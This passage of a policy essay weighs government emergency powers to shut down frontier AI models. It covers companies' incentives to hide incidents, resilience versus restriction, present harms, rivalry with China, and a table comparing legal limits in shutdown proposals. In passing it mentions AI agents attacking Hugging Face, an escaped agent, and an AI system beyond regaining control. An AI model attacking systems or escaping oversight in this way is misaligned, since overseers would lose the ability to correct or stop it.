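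Officials have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, because criminals could use it before the developer fixed the flaw. But officials could still publish the standard by which they judge it. Hoefer points out that CAISI already tests frontier models, but that no published rule links its findings to particular restrictions.

Some central authority is also hard to avoid, because otherwise the decision to shut down a model stays with a company that profits from keeping it online. In TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off*, the technology executive Mike Litvinenko proposes giving that power to a public body with technical expertise, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. Ryoji Morii, another executive, warns that officials could abuse the power if too few people held it, but that spreading it among too many would make it useless in an emergency.

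### Companies that stop reporting

The government depends on developers for most of its information about frontier models. If a company expects a report to lead to a shutdown, it has a reason to test less, write less down and interpret "incident" narrowly.

A rough calculation shows how strong this incentive could be. A company that earns $10 billion a year from a model would lose about $520 million if the model went offline for 19 days, roughly as long as Fable 5 did. The maximum penalty for failing to report an incident under California's SB 53 is $1 million. If reporting an incident raised the chance of such a shutdown by even 0.2 percentage points, the company's expected loss would exceed the maximum fine. This leaves out the damage to the company's reputation if someone discovered the concealment, which could cost much more than the fine.

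Two events in 2026 could make companies and researchers more cautious about reporting problems with AI. Amazon's researchers reported a flaw in Fable, and the government took the model offline. OpenAI published a detailed account of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and California's attorney general later investigated and sued OpenAI. Neither event proves that anyone has since held back a report, and OpenAI could not easily have stayed silent because Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion.

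Employees may also become more reluctant to speak. In the San Francisco case, 38 people from major AI companies told the court that the government's actions against Anthropic could "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand the technology and how people might misuse it.

Governments can reduce the problem by separating reports from punishment. In American aviation, pilots and controllers send confidential safety reports to NASA, which cannot fine them. The Federal Aviation Administration can fine them, but it generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An AI law could similarly protect developers that report quickly and punish concealment much more heavily. But the government couldn't promise to leave a dangerous model running, so developers would still have some incentive to stay silent. Embedded evaluators and protected whistleblowers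 would make the government less dependent on what companies chose to report.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reject the idea that AI needs exceptional treatment. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools and change how they work. This slow pace would leave time to regulate AI in ordinary ways and keep people in control.

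They recommend resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, rather than restricting who can have powerful models. Model developers often can't tell whether a use is harmful. A request for a persuasive email could come from a salesperson or a fraudster, but an email filter can check the sender and the links. Restriction also becomes harder to enforce as models get cheaper to build. If restriction leaves only a few permitted models, a flaw in one can affect everyone who relies on it.

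Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make society less safe if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Such measures, they say, would lead to less competition, fewer open models and fewer tools for defenders.

The Hugging Face intrusion supports part of this argument, since the victim itself stopped the attack and investigated it with an open-weight model. But AI's share of the research at Anthropic has grown much faster than the adoption the essay predicts for most of the economy. An AI company may be a special case, since its staff know the technology well and few rules slow them down.

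Resilience works best when defenders can recover from one attack and prepare for the next. It offers much less protection against a pandemic that kills millions before a vaccine is ready, or an AI system that nobody can regain control of. Restrictions can also give defenders time to prepare, which was the purpose of Anthropic's limited release of Mythos.

The two camps disagree more about shutdowns than about detection. In a later joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and forecasters who expect very rapid progress agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting are useful. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

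### Present harms and rivalry with China

Critics argue that planning for a rogue superintelligence takes officials' and legislators' limited time away from helping people whom AI is already hurting. In a survey of nearly 6,000 people in 19 markets, cited by TechRound, the biggest worries about AI were cybercrime, hacking and fraud, followed by misinformation and deepfakes. An emergency law with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would not help someone who lost their savings to a voice-cloning scam.

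This is a fair complaint about those thresholds, but some of the preparations would help with both kinds of harm. Incident reports could reveal a wave of fraud as well as an escaped agent, and a company that can suspend a dangerous account can also suspend a fraudster's. The worries also overlap more than the critics suggest, because hacking is among the main concerns of both the public and planners.

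Critics argue that security measures push other countries towards Chinese models and encourage the US and Chinese governments to race. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the June order and advertised access without borders. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

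That growth was well under way before the June order, so the order can't explain most of it. Graylin and Rosenwasser attribute the growth partly to earlier chip restrictions, which they think pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. Z.ai must have prepared its release before June 12, though the order gave it a useful sales argument.

They also dispute the claim that the United States can't regulate AI because China won't. More than 700 Chinese generative AI models had completed the required government filing by the end of 2025. These filings weaken the case for an unrestricted race, but they support ordinary regulation more than emergency powers.

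Defenders can reply that the choice of law caused much of the diplomatic damage in June. Export controls distinguish between Americans and foreigners, so the order seemed aimed at allies. A shutdown law based on the model's danger would apply to all its users equally, but it would not remove the rivalry with China. In RAND's exercises, players who learned of China's push to build AGI often wanted to speed up American development. A public declaration of an AI emergency could likewise lead Beijing to speed up its own.

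### Would limits written in advance work?

The defenders' main answer to all these objections is that governments will act in a crisis whether or not anyone has planned for it. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes a scenario in which a regulator has to stop several companies' systems at once but has no means of doing so. Such a regulator would probably stretch whatever law it could find. Christakis concludes that this happened in June. By his account, officials apparently wanted Fable and Mythos offline for everyone, but no law clearly allowed that, so they used one that covered only foreigners. A law written beforehand could have specified what evidence officials needed, what steps they had to try first and when the order would end.

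This argument is persuasive about June, but the Pentagon case shows that limits written in advance can fail to restrain officials. The 2018 law required a written finding that the action was necessary and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. It also gave the supplier a right to respond and 60 days to go to court. The Pentagon still used the law against an American company over a contract dispute, and the appeals court accepted its judgement. A new power could also lead officials to act more often, because they have reason to hesitate when their legal authority is doubtful.

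The defenders' answer also depends on whether the plans contain the promised limits, and many contain only some of them:

| Plan or action | Time limit | Court review | Role of legislators | How the measure ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP's bill | One year | Appeals against permit decisions | Only Congress can extend the emergency | It lapses |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Appeals court, after the order takes effect | Report on each order, with no deadline | Not defined |
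| British peers' clause | None | High Court, but perhaps not for the shutdown order itself | Explanation to Parliament within seven days | Company reports on the incident and takes measures to prevent another |
| Gruetzemacher | None | None | None | Officials verify that the threat is gone |
| Wasil and colleagues | None | None | None | Not defined |
| June export order | None | A customer sued, but the order ended first | Members of Congress wrote to ask for reasons | Private negotiation |

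Other proposals include some of the limits on the list. Anthropic's October draft requires a judge's approval before any block, and Gladstone's plan lets a company sue for its losses afterwards. ControlAI's licensing plan has no time limit or appeal. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft and California's shutdown power is only a recommendation, so legislators can still decide which limits to include.

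An expiry date or a seven-day deadline is much easier to enforce than a requirement that measures be "necessary" or "proportionate". Those words require a judgement about danger, and judges often defer to officials on national security. A fixed time limit leaves little room for such deference. Limits also differ in what happens if nobody acts, since a national emergency continues as long as the President renews it, whereas an emergency under CAIP's bill would lapse.

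An official could get around an expiry date by issuing a new order the day the old one ends. A law could prevent this by requiring new evidence, or the consent of a judge or legislature, for a second order.
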